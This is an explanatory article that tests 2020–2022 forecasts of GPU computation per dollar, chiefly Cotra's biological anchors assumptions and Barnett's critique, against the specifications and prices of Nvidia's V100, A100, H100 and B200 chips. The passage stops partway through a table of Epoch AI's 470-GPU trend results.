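# GPU price-performance forecasts of 2020–2022 compared with Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell chips

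## How the computation a dollar buys is measured

GPU price-performance is the speed of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in large AI systems, divided by its price. An AI model is produced by a long computation called a training run. Price-performance matters to forecasts of AI because the largest training run a developer can afford depends on the budget and on how much computation each dollar buys. Several forecasts made between 2020 and 2022 assumed that computation per dollar would double about every two to three years.

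Nvidia's chips made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Since the first of these forecasts, Nvidia has sold three generations of chips, the A100 (from 2020), the H100 (from 2022) and Blackwell (from 2024), which are enough to test the forecasts against. But each chip has several speeds and several prices, and the choice among them can change the result by more than the forecasts differed from one another.

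### Operations, chips and number formats

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), which Nvidia confusingly writes as "FLOPS". Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes about two billion FLOP, since each of the million entries in the result needs a thousand multiplications and about as many additions. A chip running at one teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s), or 10^12 operations per second, does this in about two thousandths of a second. Training a neural network consists mostly of such matrix multiplications, and training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

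The entries of a matrix product do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once. The H100 has 16,896 general-purpose arithmetic units and 528 tensor cores (NVIDIA, 2022). Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced with the V100 in 2017, are circuits that multiply small matrices and add the result to a running total. They do this much faster than the general-purpose units. The A100 does 16-bit arithmetic at 78 TFLOP/s on its general-purpose units and at 312 TFLOP/s on its tensor cores.

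"16-bit" means that the chip uses 16 bits to store each number. A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, some for the exponent (how large the number is) and the rest for the mantissa (its digits). FP32 has 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 both have 16. BF16 gives more of its bits to the exponent than FP16 does, so it covers a wider range with less precision. The H100 added two FP8 formats, one with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, the other with five and two. Eight bits allow only 256 patterns, against 65,536 for sixteen, but neural networks tolerate this low precision in much of their arithmetic.

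Chips can process numbers with fewer bits faster. The circuits that multiply them take up less silicon, so designers can fit more on a chip, and the numbers themselves take up less memory and less time to move. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the number of operations per second.

Using a number format with fewer bits brings a real gain if the model trains equally well, but that gain doesn't come from a better chip. One way to separate the two is to count bit-operations per second, which is peak operations per second times the number of bits in the format. The H100 does 989 trillion dense operations per second in 16 bits and 1,979 trillion in 8 bits. Both come to about 16 quadrillion bit-operations per second, so switching to 8 bits doesn't raise this measure by itself.

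### What the data sheets list

The figures below come from Nvidia's data sheets for the V100 (2019), A100 (2021) and Blackwell (2026), and from its H100 product page. All four columns describe the version that large AI developers mostly buy, which plugs into a multi-GPU server board. Speeds are peak rates for dense computation, in TFLOP/s.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
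| FP32, general-purpose units | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 75 |
| TF32, tensor cores | – | 156 | 494 | 1,100 |
| FP16, tensor cores (and BF16 from the A100 on) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| FP8, tensor cores | – | – | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| FP4, tensor cores | – | – | – | 9,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 or 32 | 40 or 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.9 | 1.6 or 2.0 | 3.35 | 7.7 |
| Maximum power (W) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

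TF32 is a tensor-core mode for FP32 data. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the GB200 NVL72, run somewhat faster than the B200 shown here and draw up to 1,200 watts each.

Most of the tensor-core speeds on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell pages are sparse peaks, which are usually twice as high as the dense ones. A developer can set some of a network's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, and tensor cores since the A100 can then skip the multiplications by zero. For the sparse peak, Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. According to the A100 data sheet, which gives both figures, the feature helps more readily with running a finished model than with training one. The dense figure, which assumes no skipping, is the right one for training on ordinary matrices. Comparing the H100's sparse 1,979 teraFLOP/s with the A100's dense 312 gives a 6.3-fold gain in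 16-bit speed, but the like-for-like gain is 3.2-fold. Halving the sparse figure does not always give the dense one. For a board of eight B300s, the later Blackwell model, Nvidia lists an FP4 speed of 144 petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second) sparse and 108 dense.

Measured price-performance also depends on the type of arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) charts 32-bit speed, the most convenient basis for a long series because older chips have it too. The B200 is only 12 percent faster than the H100 in general-purpose 32-bit (FP32) arithmetic, but 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic, which is much closer to what developers run.

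Comparing speed per chip can mislead because GPUs contain different amounts of silicon. The H100 is a single 814-square-millimetre piece. Every Blackwell GPU has two pieces joined by a fast link, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Per piece, the B200's 16-bit speed is only about 14 percent above the H100's. A buyer pays for both pieces, which is a good reason to divide the speeds in the table by price before drawing any conclusion from them.

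### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the dense peak that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100 percent, partly because of the limited memory bandwidth shown in the table. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so a program must perform about 295 operations for every byte it fetches to keep the tensor cores busy. The corresponding number is about 153 for the 80-gigabyte A100 and about 292 for the B200, so the requirement roughly doubled with the H100 and barely changed with the B200. In a large cluster, the chips also spend time waiting for one another's results.

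### Which price

The narrowest measure of a GPU's price covers only the bare module, which is the GPU with its memory. The module must be installed in a server before it can train a model. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server combines eight GPUs with two Intel processors and the switches that link the GPUs. It draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or nearly 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 1.0 for the GPU alone. To compare generations consistently, Epoch AI divides the price of a whole DGX server by eight.

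Servers also need a network, electricity and a building. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs. It estimates that on average 44 percent went to the AI chips, 29 percent to the rest of the server (including the seller's markup) and 17 percent to the network between servers, leaving about 10 percent for energy. At these shares, a chip and its portion of the server together cost about 1.7 times as much as the chip alone, or about twice as much with the network included. The breakdown excludes the building, so the full data-centre cost is higher.

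A rental price, in dollars per GPU-hour, covers all of this, along with the provider's staff, its profit and the hours when the machine stands empty. Rental prices depend on the terms. On-demand customers pay by the hour without commitment, contract customers reserve machines for months or years, and spot customers pay less but the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training runs both from cloud rental prices and from hardware and energy costs. Rental prices gave totals about twice as high on average, but the growth in cost was almost the same, at 2.5 times a year with rental prices and 2.4 times without. Rental prices therefore seem decent for estimating the trend in cost, but poor for estimating what a developer with its own chips or a private deal pays.

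Production cost is what Nvidia spends on the silicon, memory and assembly of one module, rather than a price any buyer pays. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates this cost and infers a gross margin (the share of the sale price left after production cost) of about 80 percent. Production cost can help explain disappointing price-performance. If computation per dollar of production cost is still improving, the engineering has kept up, but the seller is taking the gain as profit instead of passing it on to buyers.

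Any of these prices can be nominal or adjusted for inflation. When prices in general are rising, adjustment makes the price of computation fall faster and so shortens the doubling time. With inflation at 3 percent a year, a nominal doubling time of 2.5 years becomes about 2.3 years after adjustment. There is no agreed price index for this adjustment. Epoch AI uses a producer price index for the data industry and states every price in dollars of October 2022, its date for the H100's release. Our World in Data uses American consumer prices, arguing that they capture what else the money could have bought.

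### Two formulas

For a developer who rents, the computation per dollar is:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per GPU-hour

A hypothetical chip has a dense peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, runs at 40 percent utilisation and rents for $2 an hour. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the chip delivers 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million.

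For a developer who buys, it is:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × lifetime in seconds ÷ cost

If the same chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and runs for four years, or about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, it delivers 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10^8 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. This formula is equivalent to the one for renting, since $40,000 spread over the 35,000 hours in four years is $1.14 an hour, compared with $2 an hour to rent. The comparison favours buying more than it should, because the $40,000 excludes electricity, the building and staff, and because the chip has to run around the clock for all four years. A chip that is idle a quarter of the time delivers a quarter less computation per dollar.

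Lifetime is the least certain number here, because GPUs keep working after developers stop using them for their largest models. For leading chips from the V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Instead of fixing a lifetime, Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as better ones appear, keeping 72 percent after a year. For a new chip, this gives about the same hourly cost as a fixed life of three years. By their estimates, the hardware that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but the training run cost only about $40 million, because that figure counts only energy and the value the hardware lost during the run.

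Utilisation and lifetime affect the level of FLOP per dollar, but not its growth rate if they stay the same from one GPU generation to the next. A forecaster who assumed too high a utilisation could therefore still be right about the doubling time. For the same reason, one can compare forecast growth in FLOP per dollar with measured growth in FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch AI distinguished the two measures when it compared its price data for 470 GPUs with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast.

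### From a ratio to a doubling time

If price-performance rises by some ratio over t years, the doubling time is:

doubling time = t ÷ log2(ratio)

If the computation a dollar buys rises fourfold in five years, it has doubled twice, so its doubling time is 2.5 years. Annual growth is 2^(1 ÷ doubling time in years) − 1, which is about 41 percent for a doubling time of 2 years, 32 percent for 2.5 years and 26 percent for 3 years. Over ten years, these rates multiply the computation per dollar by 32, 16 and about 10. Some sources measure growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) instead. A 2.5-year doubling time is 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold rise every 8.3 years.

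The formula uses only the two endpoints, so its result depends on whether they are comparable. Epoch AI reports that the H100 of 2022 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016, or a doubling every 1.5 years. The same overview puts the long-run doubling time at roughly 2.5 years. At least part of the difference must come from tensor cores, which the P100 did not have. Adding them was a change that could happen only once, but the formula spreads the gain over six years as if it were steady growth.

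Only four years separate the A100 from the B200, so using inconsistent prices can substantially change the estimated doubling time. Over four years, doubling times of 2, 2.5 and 3 years correspond to gains of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5 times. Suppose the true gain is threefold, but someone divides the A100's speed by the price of the bare module and the B200's by a price that includes the server. With the cost shares from Cottier and colleagues, the measured gain would be about 1.8 times, and the estimated doubling time would be 4.7 years instead of 2.5.

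## What forecasters assumed in 2020

In 2020, published doubling times for GPU price-performance ranged from about 1.5 to 5 years, which implies a gain of between fourfold and a hundredfold over a decade. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, chose 2.5 years for her biological anchors model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the model as the landmark forecast of its time.

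### The trends on record

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, found that floating-point speed per dollar had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since the 1940s, doubling every 2.3 years. For the quarter-century before 2015, it gave a faster rate of tenfold about every four years. The economist William Nordhaus, one of the survey's sources, also found that the pace varied, with growth of less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent a year in the two decades after 1980.

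GPU price-performance appeared to improve much more slowly in the 2010s. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) collected 32-bit (FP32) peak speeds and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia, and followed the chips that offered the most speed per dollar. Their speed per dollar rose at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. As a check, AI Impacts used old copies of a web page on which the benchmarking site Passmark ranked GPUs by measured performance per dollar. The highest scores appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, which doubled every 3.7 years.

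Asya Bergal extended this work in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), using 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs on sale between 2011 and early 2020. She adjusted the prices for inflation, dropped the cheapest 5 percent in each short period as probable one-off bargains, and fitted a trend to the cheapest that remained. She also separated the number formats, and for 16-bit arithmetic she tracked both ordinary operations and fused multiply-adds, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third in one step. Tensor cores do only fused multiply-adds.

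The table lists the AI Impacts estimates. "Launch" means the manufacturer's recommended price at release, and "active" means the price sellers charged at each date.

| Period | Measure | Years per tenfold gain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the 1940s | Floating-point speed, CPUs | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 25 years to 2015 | Mixed benchmarks | 4 | 1.2 |
| 8–10 years to 2017 | FP32 peak, GPUs, launch | 10–16 | 3.0–4.8 |
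| To early 2017 | Passmark score, GPUs | 12 | 3.7 |
| 2007–2020 | FP32 peak, GPUs, launch | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| 2011–2020 | FP32 peak, GPUs, active | 17 | 5.1 |
| 2014–2020 | FP16 peak, GPUs, launch | 8 | 2.4 |
| 2015–2020 | FP16 peak, GPUs, active | 10 | 3.0 |
| 2014–2020 | FP16 fused multiply-add, GPUs, launch | 4 | 1.2 |
| 2015–2020 | FP16 fused multiply-add, GPUs, active | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Bergal trusted the active prices more, and her headline estimates are 17, 10 and 5 years per tenfold gain, or doubling times of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists her FP32 doubling time as 4.4 years, between her launch-price and active-price figures.

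*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) cites an analysis by the Median Group, another research group, which found that prices had halved about every 3.5 years over the preceding decade. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes a much faster rate than any of these estimates. Epoch AI puts it at a doubling every 1.08 years, or about 25-fold in five years.

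### Why the estimates disagreed

Huang's law is the easiest to set aside because it describes chip speed, not price. A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much counts as progress under the law, even though its price-performance is unchanged. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) adds that the law is based on a narrow set of recent Nvidia designs and mixes number formats, from FP16 down to FP4.

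Most of the spread in Bergal's own results comes from the number format. A GPU has limited space, so adding 16-bit units leaves less room for 32-bit ones. During the 2010s, designers shifted space towards 16-bit units, and the price of 16-bit arithmetic fell faster than that of 32-bit arithmetic. Bergal suspected that this faster fall was partly "catching up" rather than a more fundamental advance.

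Bergal's price-performance series for fused multiply-adds covers only five years, and the first GPUs with tensor cores arrived in the middle of it. Some of them were better value than existing GPUs by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2. The trend in the series, a tenfold gain every 4.5 years, comes to roughly 13-fold over the five years. Without that one-time jump, the gain is roughly fourfold, which is a doubling time of 2.5 years instead of 1.4. This correction is crude, but it suggests that the fastest GPU estimate of 2020 mostly reflected a moderate trend plus one change in design.

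The measured trend also depends on which chips are counted. AI Impacts tracked the best value on the market at each date, rather than the typical or the fastest GPU. Epoch AI later found that price-performance doubled every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at each date and every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically used.

The data also had problems. The 2017 analysis left out many chips because they had no listed price. According to its write-up, the group looked for errors whenever a result seemed unbelievable, which tends to leave believable errors in place. AI Impacts called its own investigation "cursed" in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* and noted that past records disagreed. Bergal had effectively one source of active prices, which drew on Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and prices there rose in 2017 when cryptocurrency miners bought up GPUs. She could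 not tell how closely retail prices tracked what a company pays for a bulk order. This last problem seems the most serious for forecasting AI, since developers train large models on data-centre chips that they buy or rent on quite different terms.

### Where hardware enters the biological anchors model

Cotra's model estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It compares the computation training would require with the computation a developer could buy.

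Cotra estimated the amount of computation needed using six biological comparisons, or anchors. According to a summary by Epoch AI, one assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, with a median of about 10^28 FLOP. Another assumes that it takes as much as all nervous systems performed over evolution, with a median of about 10^41 FLOP. The other four start from the brain's processing power and fall in between. All six estimates assume the algorithms of 2020.

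The amount a developer could buy in a given year is a product of three factors:

effective computation = spending on the training run × FLOP per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years after that, and that FLOP per dollar would not exceed 10^24. She also assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, enough to buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP at her 2025 price.

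The ceiling is 2.5 million times the 2025 level, or just over 21 doublings. At a constant 2.5 years per doubling, FLOP per dollar would reach it around 2078. Lennart Heim notes in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that Cotra used a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and flattens gradually as it nears its limit. By his account, the forecast allows about half as many orders of magnitude of further progress by 2100 as the world had seen in the previous sixty years.

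With all the inputs combined, the model gave about an 8 percent chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

An error in the starting level has a fairly small effect in this model. If FLOP per dollar in 2025 were wrong by a factor of ten, hardware progress alone would take 8.3 years to make up the difference. But Cotra also assumed that spending would double about every two years after 2025 and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. While all three factors grow at these rates, effective computation rises tenfold in under three years. An error in the growth rate has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. If the price of computation halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, a dollar buys about seven times less computation in 2050 and, if the ceiling is ignored, about fifty times less in 2075.

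### The starting level

Cotra based her level on the V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip when she wrote most of the report. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her later description of the estimate: a rental price of about $1 an hour and a utilisation of about one third. The V100's dense peak in 16-bit tensor arithmetic is 125 TFLOP/s, so the renter's formula gives:

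1.25 × 10^14 × 1/3 × 3,600 ÷ 1 = 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

Two doublings in five years would raise the reconstructed 2020 level of 1.5 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^17, 50 percent more than the 4 × 10^17 she entered for 2025. At that rate, her 2025 figure implies 10^17 in 2020. Rounding could explain the gap, since a rental price of $1.50 or a utilisation of 22 percent would close it. But if the reconstructed level is right, her 2025 figure assumes a doubling time of about 3.5 years for the first five years, longer than the one she used afterwards.

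Using a rental price has a much larger effect. In 2017, the best consumer GPU in Bergal's data cost $0.03 at launch for each billion FP32 operations per second. At one-third utilisation over a four-year life, that comes to about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nine times Cotra's V100 figure, even though it uses the slower 32-bit format. AI Impacts disregarded cloud computing in 2017 because renting had cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of getting computation in 2015.

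The consumer figure is far too favourable for a large training run because it covers only the bare card. One participant in the discussion thread *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance?* argued that electricity, data centres and scientists' salaries cost more than the hardware. The cost breakdown by Cottier and colleagues contradicts this for electricity, at least in the largest runs. Cotra's use of a rental price is reasonable for a developer without its own data centre. She later thought that large AI companies got computation two to three times more cheaply, which was one reason she raised her 2025 value to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022.

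### The growth rate

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time is a compromise between the rates of two periods. Until the mid-2000s, computing power per dollar roughly followed Moore's law in the loose sense, doubling every one to two years. From about 2008 to 2018, by her reading, effective FLOP per dollar doubled only every three to four years.

She thought the recent period was probably the better guide, all else equal, because it was likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology. She saw little sense in extrapolating a ten-year slowdown over a future period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that the A100 improved on the V100 by enough to fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

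An appendix to her report approaches the question from the engineering side. Heim summarises it as a list of gains that could multiply together over the next twenty years or so:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over longer product cycles | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer useful life | 2 |
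| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
| Total | 144 |

The itemised gains come to 144-fold in twenty years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. This is a little short of the forecast doubling every 2.5 years, which would give 256-fold. Cotra also expected some gains from sources she could not itemise, including unforeseen improvements to silicon and a possible move to other technologies, such as optical computing.

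Cotra expected the one-time, sixfold gain from specialised chips soonest, within five to ten years. The larger of its two components, a factor of about three, was cheaper communication, meaning moving data to and from the circuits that do the arithmetic. She estimated that communication made up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a GPU. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom she consulted, understood that recent chips were already doing more arithmetic for each number they moved, and placing memory closer to the arithmetic circuits would increase that ratio further.

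A threefold gain from reducing communication costs is rather optimistic. If communication accounts for 80 percent of the total cost and arithmetic for 20, cutting communication to the same cost as arithmetic lowers the total from 100 to 40, a 2.5-fold gain. With a 70/30 split, the gain is only 1.7-fold. In either case, a threefold gain would require communication to cost less than arithmetic.

The other component was a roughly twofold gain from switching to 8-bit arithmetic from 16-bit. Cotra counted this in full as a gain in FLOP per dollar, so her forecast should be tested against chip speeds in whichever number format developers use in practice.

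Unlike the others, the last three factors of two on the list depend on progress slowing down. If new chips bring smaller improvements, manufacturers can sell each design for longer and buyers can keep each chip for longer. Heim sums this up as hardware first getting better and then getting cheaper. Comparing only chip speeds and prices would miss any gain from a longer useful life.

### How much confidence Cotra had in it

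Cotra had little confidence in these numbers. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, she described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". In the report, according to Hadshar's excerpts, she named the hardware prices as the forecast most likely to be "knowably mistaken", meaning wrong in a way that existing information would expose. Other inputs were far more uncertain, but nobody could look up the answer. The semiconductor industry writes detailed forecasts of hardware costs, but she had not read them or interviewed any hardware experts. She considered the forecast most plausible up to about 2040.

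Cotra had focused on how much computation training would require. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the model's estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Compared with that range, the difference between a halving time of 2.5 and 3.5 years for the price of computation looks minor, at least for the next few decades.

### Barnett's objections

Barnett called the report the most useful one he had seen on the subject, but he thought its hardware forecast was too optimistic. Prices had halved about every 3.5 years in the previous decade, and he expected newer data to look worse because of the GPU shortage at the time. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors used proportionally less power and so let chips run faster without overheating. The speed of the world's top supercomputers had also been growing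 more slowly.

He thought the older, faster trend was weak evidence for Cotra's forecast, and the A100 even weaker. He found it hard to believe that engineers would suddenly find a way to speed up again after a decade of slower progress. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He gave about a 20 percent chance that progress would speed up over the next twenty years and stay faster for another thirty, and so about an 80 percent chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

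Readers of his post disputed whether he had the right trend. One suggested that the price of computation in general might well halve every 3.5 years while the price for large AI training runs fell faster, thanks to specialised chips, better networks and lower precision. Bergal's results already supported this, with 16-bit arithmetic getting cheaper much faster than 32-bit. It also fits Epoch AI's later *Chip performance per dollar*, which puts the doubling time for AI chips from 2023 to 2025 at 1.7 years.

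Another reader supported Barnett by pointing to the cost of chip factories. The cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles only about every 25. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost all of world output by around 2080, so the growth in computation per dollar must slow before then. A third participant replied that each new factory also produces far more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly stable. The factory argument applies to the later decades of Cotra's forecast and hardly affects the 2020s.

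Barnett's main objection, however, was that Cotra gave a wide probability distribution for the computation that training would require, but single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. The final distribution, with a median of about 2052, therefore leaves out uncertainty about those three. He acknowledged that she had tested more conservative and more aggressive values separately and made modest claims for the result. He still thought that readers would take the headline distribution to cover more uncertainty than it did.

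Barnett is right that uncertainty about hardware prices should widen the distribution, but the size of the effect depends on the horizon. If the halving time could be anywhere from two to four years, FLOP per dollar would grow by a factor of between about 80 and 5,800 by 2050. That spread of nearly two orders of magnitude is large for a budget, but it adds little to the width of a distribution that already covers more than twenty. A commenter also pointed out that a wider distribution puts more probability on early dates as well as late ones, so allowing for uncertainty in hardware prices should raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030. Barnett's conclusion that the distribution should be both wider and later depends on his slower central estimate as well as on the missing uncertainty.

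Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, discussed the critique on his blog. In his reply, Barnett agreed that it would be wrong to forecast slower hardware progress and leave everything else in the model unchanged. But he doubted that better algorithms would make up for the slower hardware progress. He argued that researchers would have more reason to look for efficient methods but less computation to test them with.

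## The A100 and the revised forecasts of 2022

Nvidia announced the A100 on 14 May 2020, four months before Cotra released her report. Her forecast used the V100 of 2017 as its reference chip, so its starting level was out of date almost at once. In August 2022 she raised that level almost tenfold but kept the 2.5-year doubling time. Other researchers also published estimates and assumptions that year. Their figures for FLOP per dollar differed by up to a factor of twenty, only partly because they applied to different years.

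### How much better the A100 was

The A100 was between 1.2 and 20 times as fast as the V100, depending on the type of arithmetic. It was 24 percent faster in general-purpose FP32 arithmetic and 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic.

The 20-fold figure comes from Nvidia's launch publicity, which DV Hardware repeated as "up to 20x". It appears to combine the 24 percent gain in FP32, the tensor cores' TF32 mode (8 times as fast as the A100's own general-purpose units) and the skipping of zeros (another factor of 2), which multiply to 19.9. A developer already training in 16 bits on the V100's tensor cores got a 2.5-fold gain.

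According to NVIDIA's *Training, Inference, Data Analytics Unified on One Platform* (2020), the DGX A100, a server with eight of the new GPUs, started at $199,000, or $24,875 per GPU including its share of the rest of the server. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia launches 5 petaflops DGX A100 and cloud centric HGX A100* lists the other components as two 64-core AMD processors, a terabyte of memory, 15 terabytes of storage, six switches and nine network interfaces. The advertised five petaflops is a sparse 16-bit figure, and the dense peak of eight A100s is 2.5 petaFLOP/s. A dollar therefore bought about 12.5 billion dense operations per second, half the number implied by the advertised figure. If the chips made up the same share of the server's cost as in the training runs that Cottier and colleagues analysed, each A100 accounted for about $15,000.

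If an A100 cost the same as a V100, the gain per purchase dollar would be the full 2.5-fold. But *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that release prices rose by an average of 14.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2025. Three years at that rate would make the A100 about 50 percent more expensive than the V100 and cut the gain to about 1.7-fold, a doubling time of roughly four years. This is a rough guess, since a long-run average may not fit a single pair of chips well.

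Rental prices allow a direct comparison. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists Google Cloud's on-demand prices as $2.939 an hour for the A100 and $2.48 for the V100. The table combines these prices with each chip's peak dense performance and uses a three-year gap between the chips.

| Measure | V100 | A100 | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
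|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed (TFLOP/s) | 15.7 | 19.5 | 1.24 | 9.6 |
| FP16 tensor speed (TFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| FP32 speed per rental dollar (TFLOP/s per $/hour) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 1.05 | 44 |
| FP16 tensor speed per rental dollar (TFLOP/s per $/hour) | 50 | 106 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The same two chips at the same two prices give a doubling time of 44 years or 2.8 years, depending on the numerical precision used. The 16-bit figure, 2.8 years, is the relevant one for AI training. It is a little longer than the 2 to 2.5 years that Cotra's technical adviser had suggested, a range that matches the gain in speed if price is ignored.

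### Cotra's revision

Cotra's new value for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, up from 4 × 10^17. Hadshar quotes her three reasons:

- The A100 was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100. The V100 was on its way out by 2020 and better suited to an estimate for 2018 or 2019.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the $1 an hour she had assumed for a V100.
- Developers had raised utilisation from about one third to about one half.

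Cotra took the middle of each range:

2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

The new 2025 value is 9.4 times the old one. The correction would be sixfold using the low ends of the ranges and 13.5-fold using the high ends, so her reasons support any value from 2.4 × 10^18 to 5.4 × 10^18.

The A100 correction is needed because Cotra used a 2017 chip to represent 2020. Three years of growth at her own rate would have raised price-performance by a factor of 2.3. Measured in 16-bit tensor arithmetic, the A100's actual gain is therefore decent evidence for her growth rate, as well as a reason to raise her estimate of price-performance in 2020. In FP32, the A100 offered almost no gain per rental dollar, so there was little to correct.

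The higher utilisation is also well supported. Lohn and Musser cite an experiment that reached 163 TFLOP/s per GPU on A100s, which is 52 percent of the dense 16-bit peak. They regarded 30 to 50 percent as roughly the most that developers could expect in practice. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a wider range for training, from 20 to 70 percent. Utilisation of 50 percent was achievable in 2022, though probably not typical. This gain can't continue for long, because going from 50 percent to full utilisation would only double the computation again.

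The discount for large companies is harder to check, since it concerns private deals. But Nvidia's list price allows a comparison with ownership. An A100 bought inside a DGX server, running at 50 percent utilisation for four years, delivers:

3.12 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 1.26 × 10^8 ÷ 24,875 ≈ 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

Cotra's corrected level for 2020 was about 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, nearly 10 times her original 10^17. Including network and electricity costs at the shares Cottier and colleagues found would lower the owner's figure to about 5.8 × 10^17. A customer renting the same chip from Google on demand would get 1.9 × 10^17 at the same utilisation. The corrected level is therefore plausible for a company that owned its hardware and got some discount, but about five times too high for one that rented at list price.

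Cotra did not change the growth rate. She had not looked into it deeply, but her understanding was that a doubling every 2.5 years had roughly held. However, she thought commercially useful AI would attract more investment in hardware research, which could make progress faster than the past trend. She treated this as a separate question from the one-time correction to the level.

At the higher level of 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that Cotra had originally priced at $1 billion in 2025 would cost about $105 million. According to Hadshar, a downturn in technology shares had also made Cotra think a billion-dollar training run by 2025 a little less likely, which partly offset the effect of the lower price. Hardware was only one of several reasons Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

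### Epoch AI's trend from 470 GPUs

In June 2022, Epoch AI tested Cotra's growth rate on much more data than earlier studies of GPU prices had used. The researchers merged a dataset of 223 GPUs from the Median Group with one of 413 from Sun and colleagues. They removed duplicates, product variants with identical specifications, and all GPUs released before 2006, since those older GPUs could not do general-purpose computing and their listed speeds were impossible to verify. This left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released from 2006 to 2021.

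For each GPU, they divided the peak FP32 speed by the price, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the result over time. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The table shows their results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| GPUs | Number | Speed per dollar: doubling time (years) | Speed alone: doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
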